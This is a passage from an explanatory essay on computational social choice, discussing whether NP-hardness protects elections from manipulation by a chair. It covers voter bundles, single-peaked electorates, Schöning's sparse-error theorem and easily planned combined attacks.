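| k-approval, k ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard | NP-hard with 2 voters |
| k-veto, k ≥ 2 | open | NP-hard with 1 voter |
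| Borda | NP-hard with 2 voters | NP-hard with 2 voters |
| Copeland | NP-hard with 3 voters | NP-hard with 3 voters |
| Maximin | polynomial time | NP-hard with 5 voters |

This hardness protects a small committee only if there are many different bundles. If a committee has twelve possible grounds for rejecting applicants, and each removes a fixed bundle of them, the chair has only 4,096 combinations to test.

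Bundles of voters have a similar effect. Suppose c leads the only rival by one vote, and the chair can persuade six of c's supporters to stay at home. Each would take along a different pair of the rival's supporters, though the pairs may overlap. The chair makes c lose outright only if the six take along just four people in total, which changes the lead by two votes. The six pairs must then be all the possible pairs among those four people, so the chair has to find a clique of four.

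Kellerhals and colleagues use this idea to show that destructive control of plurality by deleting bundles is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of people the chair persuades, even with two candidates and at most three people in each bundle. When bundles may be larger, the problem is W[2]-hard, even if bringing someone along is always mutual.

### Single-peaked electorates

Votes in real elections often follow a pattern. An electorate is single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged along a line, for instance from left to right, so that each voter has a favourite position and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. Voters with the same favourite position may still disagree about whether a candidate to its left is better than one to its right.

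Rothe and Schend cite *The Shield That Never Was*, a 2011 paper by Faliszewski and co-authors, for the finding that restricting voters to single-peaked preferences can remove the NP-hardness of control. Plurality is an example. In a single-peaked election, a voter's favourite is c exactly when the voter prefers c to the nearest candidate on each side, because the voter likes candidates further away even less. The score of c therefore depends only on c's two neighbours.

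Suppose adding some set of spoilers lets a rival w catch up with c. The chair needs to keep only the added spoilers next to c or w, and w itself if w is a spoiler, because removing the rest changes neither score. So if any plan succeeds, one with at most five spoilers also succeeds. With a pool of 40, the chair has about 760,000 sets to test instead of 1.1 trillion, and the number to test grows only polynomially with the size of the pool.

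Deleting candidates is just as manageable. The chair chooses w and the candidates who will be the neighbours of c and w. The chair must then delete everyone between c or w and their chosen neighbours, and can keep everyone else.

The elections in the plurality hardness proof are not single-peaked. In the 43-voter example, some voters rank b1 first, some b2 and some b3, all with w second. A single-peaked voter's top two candidates are always adjacent on the line, so b1, b2 and b3 would all have to be next to w, which can have at most two neighbours.

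Restricting voters to single-peaked preferences does not make every related problem easy. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* describes results on plurality elections in which each party nominates one candidate. Under this restriction, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a party has a nominee who wins whomever the other parties nominate. Deciding whether the party could win under some choice of nominees by all parties remains NP-complete. The easier problem is again the one facing those who want to block a candidate.

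Few electorates are exactly single-peaked. In the Oakland school board election, each of the three candidates beat one rival head-to-head and lost to the other, which cannot happen in a single-peaked electorate. The algorithm for plurality may fail when even a few voters don't fit the pattern, though a chair could use it to generate plans and check them against the actual votes.

### What hardness still rules out

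One reply to the objection is that planning remains NP-hard even for a chair who knows every vote. Faliszewski and colleagues point out in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* that this makes the hardness results stronger, because a chair may learn a lot from polls, canvassing, registration records or lists of donors, but seldom everything.

The hardness results carry over to broader models of partial information, but they do not show that every poorly informed chair faces a harder calculation. A chair who knows nothing about the votes has almost nothing to calculate and has to guess, so uncertainty protects c whatever the complexity of the problem.

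Another reply is that NP-hardness limits even algorithms that occasionally make mistakes. Faliszewski and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Uwe Schöning, which implies that P = NP if a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem makes errors on only a "sparse" set of inputs, meaning that the number of errors among inputs of length n stays below some fixed power of n.

The theorem still allows an algorithm to be right almost all the time. There are about 10³⁰ inputs that are 100 bits long. An algorithm that errs on one in a quadrillion of them would make about 10¹⁵ errors at that length, far more than 100³, which is a million. If the number of errors kept growing exponentially with n, the errors would not be sparse and the theorem would not apply, even though a chair using the algorithm would hardly ever encounter one.

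Faliszewski and colleagues describe NP-hardness as only a first step towards security. Yang defends the theoretical work as the foundation for understanding which problems are difficult and why. That is a good reason to classify control problems, but a weaker claim than the original hope that complexity would keep chairs from cheating.

### Attacks that were never hard

Even if every control problem that is hard in theory were also hard in practice, the chair could often choose another attack. Turnout drives and voter suppression are easy to plan under plurality, approval voting and Borda, so computational hardness does not protect these rules against them.

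The formal result that the problem is easy assumes complete knowledge, but a rough attack works even if the chair doesn't know how any particular person votes. Suppose 80% of the people in one district support c and 10% support the closest rival under plurality. If the chair moves the polling place and 100 typical voters stay at home, c's lead shrinks by about 70 votes.

A chair can also combine attacks. Suppose c has ten first-place votes and a has seven, and the chair may delete two voters and add one. Deleting two supporters of c leaves c ahead 8–7, and adding one supporter of a leaves c ahead 10–8, but doing both produces an 8–8 tie. Planning this attack only requires counting, since each change closes the gap by one vote. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that a chair can plan such combined attacks in polynomial time under various voting rules, but they also give an example of a rule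 for which planning a combined attack is harder than planning each attack separately.
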